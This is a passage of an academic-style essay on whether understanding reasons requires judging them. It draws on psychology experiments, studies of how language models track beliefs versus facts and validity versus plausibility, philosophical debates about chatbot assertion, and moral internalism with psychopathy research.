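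The effect of opinions was less consistent in the colour experiments. In one, the 84 participants answered yes 26 milliseconds more slowly after claims that went against their views, but in the other, the 226 participants showed no such difference overall. In both experiments, people were slower after false claims than after true ones when the claims went against their views. There was no reliable difference when the claims supported their views, so readers apparently check the facts less carefully when they like the conclusion.

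The psychology students also read unflattering sentences, such as "Psychologists are very unpopular." They were slower to press the key for "true" after these than after harmless or flattering ones, although other students had judged the two kinds about equally likely to be true (44% and 46%). This makes it harder to say that readers in these tasks are taking a position in Habermas's sense, because a student can react to an unflattering remark about her future profession before she has considered whether there are reasons to believe it.

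Jos van Berkum and colleagues (2009) looked for similar reactions to moral statements. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people with contrasting political and ethical outlooks filled in an attitude survey. Some items began "I think euthanasia is an acceptable", and others had "unacceptable" in the same place. Within about a quarter of a second of a word that made the statement clash with the reader's values, the recordings differed from those for statements that fitted them. Strong disagreement also affected how readers processed the word's meaning. This is the best evidence that people react to claims about what is right as quickly as they do to claims of fact. But the survey asked for their opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would react the same way if they were only trying to understand someone else's.

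Disagreeing with a moral statement may also differ from finding that a sentence makes no sense. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, had people read short texts containing something either morally wrong or odd in meaning. The brain's response to the moral violations came earlier and was stronger towards the back of the head. They take this to support the view that readers process the two kinds of violation by partly different mechanisms.

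### Epistemic vigilance

People would be easy to deceive if they believed everything they understood. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people could not depend on communication as much as they do without abilities that protect them from false information, which the researchers called epistemic vigilance. A hearer can be vigilant about the speaker, by asking whether he is honest and well informed, or about the message, by comparing it with what she already believes.

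Sperber and his colleagues treat vigilance and comprehension as separate processes, both triggered by what a speaker says. A hearer trusts the speaker tentatively in order to work out what he means, and believes him only if her vigilance gives her no reason for doubt. This account fits the evidence better than either Descartes's or Spinoza's. Abendroth and colleagues describe the checking in the epistemic Stroop task as a basic form of vigilance. They also argue that it happens while people are still processing the sentence, whereas Gilbert placed it at a later stage.

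Checking and comprehension could be separate processes even if they run at the same time. If so, one might fail while the other keeps working. Something like this may have happened to Gilbert's interrupted students. They had trouble remembering which sentences were false, but they were hardly more likely to mistake a sentence they had seen for a new one (9% against 8%).

Vigilant hearers can also remember who made a strange claim instead of accepting or rejecting it. Mermelstein, Barlev and German (2021) tested this in *She Told Me About a Singing Cactus* and found that people were better at remembering who had told them about a counterintuitive concept than who had told them about an ordinary one. A hearer who remembers the singing cactus as something a particular woman said does what Brandom's scorekeeper does when he records a commitment without sharing it. The hearer can find out later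 whether the woman is reliable.

### Claims and the reasons for them

Nearly all of these experiments used single statements. To notice that "Soft soap is edible" is false, a reader only has to compare it with what she remembers. Judging a reason means deciding whether one thing supports another, and she can get this wrong even if she knows all the facts. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people judge claims than about how they judge reasons.

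Some psychologists have studied how people judge arguments and evidence, usually by asking them for their judgments. In research that Abendroth and Richter cite, Keiichi Kobayashi gave arguments for and against introducing daylight-saving time in Japan to undergraduates, who found the arguments for their own side considerably more convincing. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each saw flaws in the evidence against their view. The participants in both studies were judging reasons, but they might not have done so if nobody had asked them to.

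A closer test of Habermas's argument would give readers two true statements joined by a bad "because", such as "The shop is closed because the door is blue", and then ask them to confirm the colour or spelling of the last word. If the bad reason slowed their answers, they would have noticed it without being asked to look for it. This test would not separate judging a reason from reconstructing it, because the reader and the imagined speaker have the same standards. To separate the two, the experimenter would need a sentence such as "She is guilty because she floated", and readers who knew why people once thought that water rejected witches. If those readers were as slow as everyone else, they would seem to be judging the reason by their own standards even though they understood the speaker's. If they were faster, they would have followed the speaker's reasoning without stopping to object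 to it.

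## Whether predicting human discourse requires judging reasons

The readers in these experiments were checking spelling or naming colours, tasks that didn't depend on whether a sentence was true or a reason was good. A language model in pretraining has to predict the next piece of text, which often does depend on how good a reason was. For example, a teacher's correction may follow a failed proof, and a conviction may follow a weak alibi. A model that could tell good reasons from bad would predict such texts better, so it seems that training a system to predict what people write must also train it to judge reasons.

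### What a predictor gains from tracking good reasons

In pretraining, a model's loss on each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A model that gives "valid" and "invalid" 50% each has a loss of 1 bit whichever word follows. If it gives "valid" 90% and "invalid" 10%, its loss is 0.15 bits when "valid" follows and 3.32 bits when "invalid" does.

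Suppose that the training texts include many arguments, each followed by an expert's verdict. Half the arguments are valid, and the experts accept 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. A model that cannot tell which arguments are valid can do no better than 50% each time, so it pays 1 bit per verdict. A model that can tell gives 90% to the verdict that an expert is likely to reach, and on average it pays

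0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Now suppose that the verdicts come from a crowd who accept 90% of the arguments that sound plausible and 10% of those that don't. Half the arguments sound plausible, and valid arguments do so no more often than invalid ones. The costs in bits are then:

| What the model can tell about an argument | Predicting an expert | Predicting a member of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
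| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Whether it is valid | 0.47 | 1 |
| Whether it sounds plausible | 1 | 0.47 |
| Both, and who is speaking | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Reconstructing each speaker's standards helps a model predict what people will say. Judging whether reasons are valid helps only where the speakers judge them well. For example, to predict what a witch-trial judge will write after recording that a woman floated, a model needs to know that he thought water rejected witches, and knowing that she was innocent would not help.

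In practice, valid arguments probably sound plausible more often than invalid ones. If 80% of valid arguments and only 20% of invalid ones sounded plausible, a model that tracked only plausibility could predict the experts' verdicts with an average loss of 0.83 bits per verdict. It would do better by learning what makes an argument valid, but that is much harder to learn. The improvement may also be small. If an expert's verdict appears once in a thousand words, reducing the loss on it from 1 bit to 0.47 reduces the average loss by about 0.0005 bits a word, and the model may be able to guess the verdict anyway from a referee's opening "Unfortunately". But validity affects much more text than just explicit verdicts. Knowing what is valid helps a model predict the next line of a textbook proof, the answers at the back of the book and the output printed below a computer program.

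So "must" is too strong, but a large model trained on a lot of careful writing can predict it better by learning which arguments hold. It also has to be able to set this knowledge aside. For example, the student who tried to prove that a number with an even square is even proved the converse instead. A model has to reproduce his mistake to predict his last line, and identify it as a mistake to predict the teacher's comment underneath.

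Habermas said that an interpreter judges by standards she herself regards as correct. The arithmetic doesn't make the experts' standards the model's own in this sense, since the model uses them to predict experts just as it uses the crowd's standards to predict the crowd.

### A character's opinion and the facts of the story

Researchers can check some of what a model has learnt by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They often train a probe, a small program that sorts texts into two classes from these numbers alone. Collin Burns and colleagues devised a probe meant to find a model's knowledge without being trained on the right answers. They used pairs of texts, one answering a question "yes" and the other "no", and trained the probe to give the two answers probabilities that added up to one and were not both close to a half. They hoped that little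 besides knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can track any yes-or-no property of the questions and still perfectly meet the requirement that its probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to one and stay away from a half. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of one and "no" a probability of zero for every question that mentions a horse, and the reverse for every other question. It would meet the requirement while detecting only whether a question mentions a horse.

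They then showed that such probes do go wrong in practice. They gave the model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In one version, they introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes picked out Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. That sentiment still left a weaker trace in the activations, so the model had represented both. It makes sense that Alice's opinion was more prominent, because if everyone copies her answers, her opinion is the best guide to the next word.

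*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models keep a character's opinion apart from the facts, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) could complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Even base models, which have had only pretraining, could do this after being given a few worked examples.

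Steele and his colleagues copied small parts of the activations from one text to another and found that the models store the colour separately from the selection of whose colour to report. Swapping the stored colour changed the answer about the facts as much as it changed the answer about Anna's belief. A different part of the activations, located at the question, determined which of these two answers the model gave.

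Some of the models could also work out a belief that the text didn't state. For example, if Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red afterwards, she should think it is blue. Three models with 7 billion parameters did this well, but three with about 3 billion were unreliable.

So prediction alone seems to be enough for a model to attribute a claim to someone without treating it as fact, as Brandom's scorekeeper does. But the text gave the cup's real colour, so the models had to keep two stated colours apart without having to work out which was correct.

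### Validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, came closer to testing whether models can judge. They wrote 1,280 short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked models whether the conclusion followed. Some valid arguments had absurd conclusions, such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." Some invalid ones had true conclusions, such as "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines." The model Qwen2.5-32B gave these percentages of correct answers:

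| Argument | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

When it answered immediately, the model did almost perfectly if validity and truth matched, and much worse if they didn't. The activations help explain this. The difference between the activations for "valid" and "invalid" closely resembled the difference between those for "true" and "false". Shifting the activations towards "true" changed models' verdicts on whether an argument was valid.

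People also tend to accept a bad argument for a conclusion they believe, so the models may have learnt this tendency from human writing. They may equally rely on whether the conclusion is true because that is easier to judge than whether the argument is valid. Either explanation would fit the calculation about experts and crowds, in which plausibility is an easy substitute for validity.

The confusion matters for interpretation because an interpreter often needs to judge an inference without accepting its premises. A chemist who couldn't do this would think Priestley had reasoned badly about his gas just because phlogiston doesn't exist. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the confusion a good deal. The scale runs from 0, where the truth of the conclusion has no effect on the verdict, to 1, where it determines the verdict. Qwen2.5-32B went from 0.35 to 0.10, and Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained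 in long reasoning, went from 0.21 to 0.01.

### Correcting a belief when asked to report it

Some models have the opposite difficulty from Alice's probes, and correct what somebody thinks when they should report it. James Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but Zou says the model responds with a request for more context and an explanation that the idea is a myth.

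Zou and his colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues found that models answered correctly 81% of the time about other people's beliefs, but 54% of the time about the user's own. If the models had been unable to represent a false belief, they should have failed with both.

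A 2026 follow-up, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, suggests that the models misunderstood the task. It tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, and the problem shrank or disappeared with some phrasings. The models tended to check the claim instead of keeping track of what the user had said. Telling them not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%.

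These models judged beliefs when they only needed to identify them. They resemble Ladurie, who was right that there were no witches but let this get in the way of explaining what the peasants thought. The 88% also counts against Habermas, because it suggests that a model can describe a belief better when it doesn't judge it. Post-training may have caused the problem, since developers want an assistant to correct its users' mistakes and have less need for it to correct people the users only mention. Nobody has shown this, though, and doing so would require comparing the same models before and after post-training.

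Given a suitable task, models can describe how people argue without answering them. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) used a model to rate 64,223 German comments about climate change on X for qualities such as rationality, civility and humour. To rate a comment's rationality, a model presumably has to recognise that the writer is giving reasons, but it doesn't have to indicate whether she is right about the climate.

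Current models still make mistakes about who knows what. A 2026 rerun of an older test, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, used 174 sets of questions about conversations in which some speakers miss part of what is said. The best models did worse than people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models which reason before they answer cope better when researchers alter familiar stories about false beliefs. But Anthropic's model Claude identified one altered story as a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, which the alteration had made wrong.

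### Training on checked answers

Training a model on prediction rewards it for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. In post-training, developers can instead reward it for solving problems correctly. They give it a mathematical problem with a known solution, or a programming task with automatic tests, let it try many times, and adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely. A plausible argument that leads to the wrong answer receives no reward, even if many people would have accepted it.

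Developers also train models on human ratings, which works differently. People compare two answers and say which is better, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. This rewards good reasoning if the raters are like the experts in the example, but it rewards whatever sounds plausible if they are like the crowd.

A model trained on checked answers could in principle learn to judge better than the people who set it problems. Suppose a physicist gives a model a calculation she has already done, and its answer differs from hers. She checks both and finds that the mistake is her own. A system that only predicted what she would write would probably have made the same mistake.

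Training on prediction might still produce such a judge. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. A model that learnt from all three could in principle predict the majority's answer and use it to correct any one of them. But training on prediction alone would not lead it to make that correction when asked to continue one particular expert's work. If an assistant with both kinds of training caught the physicist's mistake, that would not show how much each kind had contributed.

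The evidence from real models is incomplete too. The base models in Steele's experiments show that learning to predict text is enough for keeping beliefs apart from stated facts. Qwen3-14B confuses validity with truth less, which may be due to its training in reasoning, but it is also a newer model of a different size. Pretraining probably gives a model many people's standards, and training on checked answers probably teaches it to rely on those that lead to correct results.

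### Monti's linguistic machines

Monti accepts that chatbots produce impressive conversation but denies that they take positions in it. He calls them "linguistic machines" that perform communication without full communicative competence and without being communicative agents. His argument starts from Habermas's three validity claims. A claim to truth depends on a speaker's relation to the natural world, a claim to rightness on her relations with other people, and a claim to sincerity on her relation to her own experience. Monti thinks that chatbots have none of these relations. When a chatbot writes that it is raining, its claim derives from claims people made in its training texts.

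He adds that people can reflect on the rules they follow and change them, whereas developers impose a chatbot's rules from outside. A user can therefore become convinced of something in a conversation with a chatbot, but the chatbot cannot be convinced in return, whatever it writes. In an earlier paper, *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti 2024), he concluded that the people who build, use and share these systems have to answer for what the systems produce.

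Some of his premises about how the systems work are out of date. In 2024, he wrote that models have no way to verify their own claims and "no 'actions' to display beyond their writing". A current coding agent that says a program works can run it, read the error message and withdraw the claim. It also edits files and sends messages, so people can now investigate whether what it does matches what it says. This matters because Habermas held that speakers prove their sincerity by their conduct and cannot prove it by argument.

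Monti also says that models cannot reason about mutual mental states, citing a 2023 study by Sean Trott and colleagues. That study found that a model was sensitive to what a character in a story believed, though less so than people were. Trott and colleagues have since tested 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), and Steele and his colleagues report that larger models were more sensitive to what characters know. So models have this ability to some degree, although it remains less reliable than in people.

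In 2026, Monti still describes chatbots as controlled mainly by content filters, which block certain words or requests. Developers do use filters, but they shape most of an assistant's behaviour through post-training. Monti says that a chatbot can neither use a word its developers have banned nor contest the ban. But an assistant can give good arguments against a rule while following it. Like many employees, it cannot change the rule.

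Monti could reply that an argument against a rule is only more performance. But he would say the same of any output, so his case would no longer rely on facts about what models can do. It would rest on the claim that a speaker has to share a form of life with her listeners, in which she has experiences, belongs to a community and answers to other people. A model wouldn't meet this condition just by becoming more capable.

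This creates a difficulty for Monti, who approvingly quotes Habermas's view that nobody can understand reasons without at least implicitly judging them. If that is right and models take no positions, they cannot understand any reasons. Yet they can follow an argument, say what a speaker would have to accept next and find the step that fails. If understanding requires only identifying and reconstructing reasons, Monti can say that models understand much of what people write while still denying that models take part in the conversation.

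### What models know about asserting

Monti's claim about sincerity parallels a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. By saying that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, then denies that she does. A hearer who treated the words only as a description of the world would find nothing wrong with them.

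Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences of this kind. The models generally accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Their responses also depended on whether anybody was asserting the sentence. In one story, a pupil called Robin has to read out "The side gate is closed" from her worksheet and add a comment of her own. She says that she doesn't believe it, which makes sense in that setting. Models that reasoned before answering were 53 percentage points more likely to accept the sentence there than when Robin asserted it.

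The researchers then tested whether the models got these results by thinking about what a speaker would say. They described a case in which Robin's evidence showed that something was so but she believed the opposite, and asked what she could say. The models answered that she could say only what she believed. When the researchers separately asked what sort of speaker might utter Moore's odd sentence, the models included Robin in this same situation, although by their own account she would never say it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learnt the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

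This gives Monti some support that doesn't depend on a form of life. The models have the information that a speaker vouches for what she asserts, but they don't consistently use it when predicting what she might say. However, a philosophy student who has memorised Moore's example might do no better, and she still vouches for her own assertions.

### Brandom's account applied to models

Brandom's account of meaning doesn't begin with experience or intentions, so it might suit language models better than Habermas's does. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think it does. They compare human ratings to the sanctions by which a community teaches its members what they may say. On their view, what is true for a conversational model depends on its exchanges with people, because it has no other access to the world. They point out that if developers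 replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training texts, the model's output would probably change to match.

The example shows that people can mislead a model, just as books can mislead a child about distant countries. It doesn't show that the apples would be rainbow-coloured in any sense. The physicist's calculation shows that an answer can also be right before people agree with it. She might at first count the model's answer as wrong because it disagrees with hers. If she then goes through both answers and changes her mind, she does so because the model's answer was right all along. This is hard to explain on a theory that agreement makes an answer correct, and Habermas meant his distinction between sound reasons and reasons that people consider sound to allow for it.

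Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that being committed to a claim means having a standing among people who can challenge you, penalise you and stop relying on your word. This standing is not an ability, so no test of a model's behaviour could show that the model had it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a standing. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, has a similar worry about responsibility. Someone turned down by a computer wants to know why, and who will answer for the decision if the reasons are bad. Schlangen doubts that commitment is ever possible without human involvement.

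Suppose Ben had shown an assistant a photograph of Anna's mushrooms and it had told him they were death caps. He could hold the assistant to what follows from that claim, for instance that her children shouldn't eat them, and could ask it about the ring on the stem. But if it were wrong and he threw away a good dinner, the assistant would lose nothing. He might complain to the company or stop using the product, as he would with a faulty thermometer. Fenoglio seems right that this is a fact about how people treat the assistant, and that making the assistant cleverer wouldn't change it.

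Fenoglio goes too far, though, when he says that models don't perform the assessment on which such standing depends. The assistant could fill in Ben's whole table, including the column on whether Anna is entitled to her claims. Brandom treats understanding a speech act as an ability, which a test can reveal. Someone can also make the assessment without having the standing, as when a foreign visitor with no standing in a court works out which witness has contradicted himself.

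Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, accommodates both points by distinguishing sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. A model is sensitive to norms if it follows them and adjusts when somebody objects. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and tells her about a replica of the Eiffel Tower topped with a cowboy hat. To be responsible, it would also have to recognise the claim as its own and see itself as bound by it. Leighton thinks this requires self-consciousness, which he says models lack entirely. He gives less argument for that than for the distinction, and relies mostly on the fact that models learnt their responses from statistical patterns, which doesn't settle what they are doing now.

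### Whether a probability is a position

A pretrained model gives every possible answer some probability. A probability of 95% for "yes" is not necessarily a yes in Habermas's sense of taking a position, nor is 50% necessarily an abstention.

An example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an argument is valid but sounds implausible, and the next word is somebody's answer to whether it is valid. An expert would say "yes" with a probability of 90%, and a member of the crowd with a probability of 10%. If the text doesn't show which of them is answering and both are equally likely, the model should give "yes" a probability of 50%.

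0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

A model that could not tell whether the argument was valid or plausible would also assign 50%. The first model has fully worked out the argument and is uncertain only about who is speaking, while the second has worked out nothing about it. Neither has abstained in Habermas's sense, because neither 50% reflects a judgment that the question is hard to settle.

Similarly, a bookmaker who offers even odds on a trial may be privately sure that the defendant is guilty and doubt only that the jury will agree. His odds are a forecast of the jury's position, and a pretrained model's probabilities are likewise a forecast of somebody's position. A simple way to check is to change the speaker named in the text. If the model's answer changes from yes to no, the model was predicting the speaker's position.

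A post-trained assistant is harder to classify, because post-training teaches the model to answer mostly as one speaker. It would be reasonable to say this speaker has a position if it gave the same verdict when a user rephrased the question, drew out its consequences, and changed it in response to good reasons but not bad ones. Zou's example is evidence by this standard that assistants do take positions, because the assistant rejects a user's belief about the brain and will not even repeat it without calling it a myth.

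On other matters, an assistant may have no settled view. Monti cites research in which models expressed different values in different contexts, and some of those researchers recommend that we stop thinking of a model as an individual with values of its own. Even in the tests on beliefs and facts, the user's phrasing made a large difference. So whether an assistant has a settled view probably depends on the subject. It can have a position on whether a proof works and defend it to any user, but have no position on whether a city should build a bridge and say whatever the conversation has led up to.

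Having a position in this sense amounts to judging a claim. Accepting a claim also means taking on the commitments that follow from it, and assistants do this less well. Leighton imagines a model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, then agrees and apologises when a user tells it that the capital is Canberra. The user can hold it to this for the rest of the conversation. But unless the developers have retrained the model or given it a memory, the next user who asks may get the answer Sydney.

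## Whether judging a reason good moves anyone to act

A person can remember what he has accepted and still not act on it. In his 1986 reply to critics, Habermas makes two claims about this that look hard to reconcile. He writes that a "rationally motivating force" is at work whenever people reach understanding through language, but a few pages earlier he concedes that moral philosophy can explain only what makes a moral judgement valid, not what leads people to put their moral insights into practice.

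### What a hearer's yes does

The first statement is about accepting what a speaker offers. If the seminar participant answers "Of course" when the professor asks for water, he takes on an obligation, and she can complain if he stays in his seat. He says yes because of her reasons, or because he trusts her to have some, so her reasons affect what happens next.

The second statement is about someone who has reached a conclusion and now has to act on it. After a long talk with his sister, a man agrees that he ought to visit their uncle in hospital on Saturday. When Saturday comes, he watches football instead. He still accepts her reasons and would repeat them if she rang.

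Habermas discusses such cases in *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998), an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*. He says there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action". He thinks good reasons do affect the will, because we have a bad conscience when we act against our better judgement. But moral insight has only the weak force of epistemic reasons, which are reasons for thinking that something is true or right. The sister's argument gave the man a reason to think he ought to visit his uncle, but it could not make him want to go. Habermas contrasts epistemic reasons with pragmatic ones, which concern how to get what one already wants. If the man had been longing to see his uncle, hearing that visiting hours ended at four would have got him off the sofa.

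So the two statements are compatible only if the "motivating force" is modest. It can lead a hearer to say yes, which puts him under an obligation, but it may not lead him to meet that obligation. This is awkward for Habermas because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his whole theory depends on the commitments people make in speaking carrying over into their later actions. The encyclopedia adds an objection from the philosopher Joseph Heath that is close to Wellmer's: a hearer can understand a claim that something is right without knowing what would justify it, let alone accepting a reason to act.

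Habermas responded to these worries by distinguishing weak from strong communicative action. In the weak form, speakers claim only that what they say is true, and their reasons guide action by informing people about the world. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed takes another road because she wants to get home. In the strong form, speakers also appeal to norms they share with their hearers, and they give reasons that "bind their wills". The same driver pulls over for an ambulance because she accepts that she should. The distinction is useful, but in drawing it Habermas concedes that much successful talk moves people only through desires they already had. His account of the strong form also doesn't explain why a driver who accepts the norm pulls over, when the man on the sofa accepted one too and stayed where he was.

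### Upbringing and law

Habermas thinks that the gap between insight and action grew when morality lost its religious basis. The hope of salvation gave people a very strong motive to obey moral commands, and he sees no secular substitute for it. He calls this a "motivational deficit" and admits that his moral theory, discourse ethics, makes it worse. The theory holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. This places moral judgement in a debate that requires people to look beyond their own interests and that ends before anyone acts.

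Something else must therefore supply the motive. In the 1986 reply, Habermas says that a universal morality depends on ways of life that suit it, and that working out when these are available is a task more for social theory than for moral philosophy. In *Justification and Application* (1991, in English 1993), he writes that a moral will is effective only if good reasons outweigh a person's other motives. Whether they do depends a good deal on upbringing. A child whose parents explained their rules and also followed them may become an adult who feels uneasy ignoring a good reason to act.

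This makes the bad conscience weaker evidence than Habermas suggests. If people get their conscience from their upbringing, guilt shows only that reasons can move people raised to respond to them. Guilt can also outlast the judgement that once went with it. A woman from a strict family may feel guilty about playing cards on a Sunday decades after deciding there is nothing wrong with it.

Upbringing prepares some people better than others to act on reasons they judge good, and in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992, in English 1996) Habermas relies on law for much of what upbringing leaves undone. Under a morality of principles, he argues, people have to work out what is right in difficult cases, find the will to do it, and meet duties that no individual can meet alone, such as feeding people in a distant famine. Legislatures and courts settle many of the difficult cases, the state threatens penalties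 to make up for weak wills, and public bodies organise the help.

In a short paper looking back on his book *Between Facts and Norms*, and sharing its title, Habermas (1999) describes law as the complement of a weak morality rooted only in individual conscience. He says conscience usually works well only among people who deal with each other face to face, whereas coercive law reaches much further. The law requires only that people obey it, whatever their motives. A taxpayer may pay for a hospital because she cares about the patients or because she fears a fine. But Habermas insists that she must also be *able* to obey out of respect for the law, so citizens must be able to regard the law as legitimate.

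Suppose she thinks the tax is fair but pays only because she fears the fine. She would pay even if she thought it unfair, so her judgement makes no difference to what she does. In this respect the law secures the conduct whether or not people's judgements move them to act, and does not strengthen the link between judging and acting.

### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree about whether someone could judge an act right and feel no motivation to do it. Motivational internalists think this is impossible, because sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good, which a person may lack. Both sides can explain the man on the sofa. If he felt even slightly motivated to go to the hospital, an internalist can say that the football appealed to him more.

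David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) set the terms of the argument. Hume thought that we use reason to learn how things are and how to get what we want, but that reason cannot make us act without a desire. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Because he also thought that morality plainly moves people, he concluded that we cannot get our moral views from reason alone.

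Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) centres on three plausible claims that cannot all be true: moral judgements are beliefs, they necessarily motivate, and no belief motivates without a separate desire. Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Many of Hume's followers instead deny that moral judgements are beliefs, and treat them as expressions of feeling or attitude.

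Smith tries to keep a version of each. He thinks that to judge an act right is roughly to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do it is irrational by her own standards. On his version of internalism, therefore, a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. A woman who has worked at a night shelter for years might, after her husband's death, still think the work right and be unable to care about it. If strict internalism were true, she couldn't really think so, but Smith can say that grief has disturbed the usual connection between her judgment and her motivation.

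Smith's main argument against externalism is about changes of mind. In his example, a friend convinces a woman on the night before an election that she should vote for the other party. If she is a good person, her motivation changes along with her opinion. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that good people care directly about honesty, or about their children and friends, and that somebody who cared about these only because it was right to do so would have made a fetish of morality.

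This is less damaging than it looks, because a mother can love her son for his own sake and also want to do what is right. She will need the desire to do right if he asks her to lie to the police for him.

### The amoralist

Externalists usually rely on the example of the amoralist, who agrees that something is wrong but sees no reason to care. If such a person is possible, judging that something is wrong does not necessarily motivate a person to act. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink argues that we can easily imagine such a person and that moral philosophers should take the amoralist's challenge seriously.

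Internalists usually reply, following the British philosopher R. M. Hare, that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. On this view, he has reconstructed everybody's reasons without judging any of them. Brink answers that the amoralist might think conventional opinion mistaken, have his own views about what is really wrong, and be just as indifferent to what he himself considers wrong.

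Smith compares the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that tells her the colour of whatever she points it at. She applies the word "red" as accurately as anyone, but many people would still hesitate to say that she has fully mastered it, because she has never seen red. Similarly, using "wrong" accurately might not be enough to make moral judgements. But the comparison supports this only if being moved matters to mastering "wrong" as seeing matters to mastering "red", and an externalist has no reason to grant that. The blind woman could also tell us a great deal about colours, including which ones people wear to funerals and why.

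Sigrún Svavarsdóttir makes the externalist case more carefully in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). In her example, Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who faces political persecution. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk but has done nothing. He readily agrees that he ought to help, but feels no motivation to do so. Someone who heard this might suspect that Patrick was lying, was depressed, or had not understood Virginia, or that he meant what he said and didn't care. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists exclude the last explanation before looking at any evidence, and that they owe a reason for doing so. She seems to be right, although an invented character cannot show that anyone like Patrick exists.

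### What psychopathic offenders know

Psychologists have studied people who come fairly close to Patrick. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that involves diminished empathy and guilt and a lack of attachment to others. People who have it show weaker bodily reactions to distress and are worse at recognising sad and fearful faces. But they do not seem to have trouble working out what other people think, as long as the task involves no emotion. Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which gives a score between 0 and 40.

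In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients. He told them stories in which children broke moral rules, for instance by hitting another child, or conventions, for instance by talking in class. Then he asked whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually answer that talking would then be fine and hitting would not. The other patients drew this distinction, but the psychopathic ones did not. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

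Blair had expected psychopathic patients to treat hitting as lightly as talking. Instead they treated talking as seriously as hitting, and said talking would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. He suggested that they wanted to show the people in charge of them how well they had learnt the rules. This is plausible, so the study may have measured their wish to leave hospital better than their grasp of morality. Interviews are also limited because much moral knowledge is tacit. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* observes that people have this knowledge without being able to put it into words or into rules that everyone would accept.

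Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) redesigned the task so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of sixteen misdeeds, told them that other people had rated eight of these as wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify the eight. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

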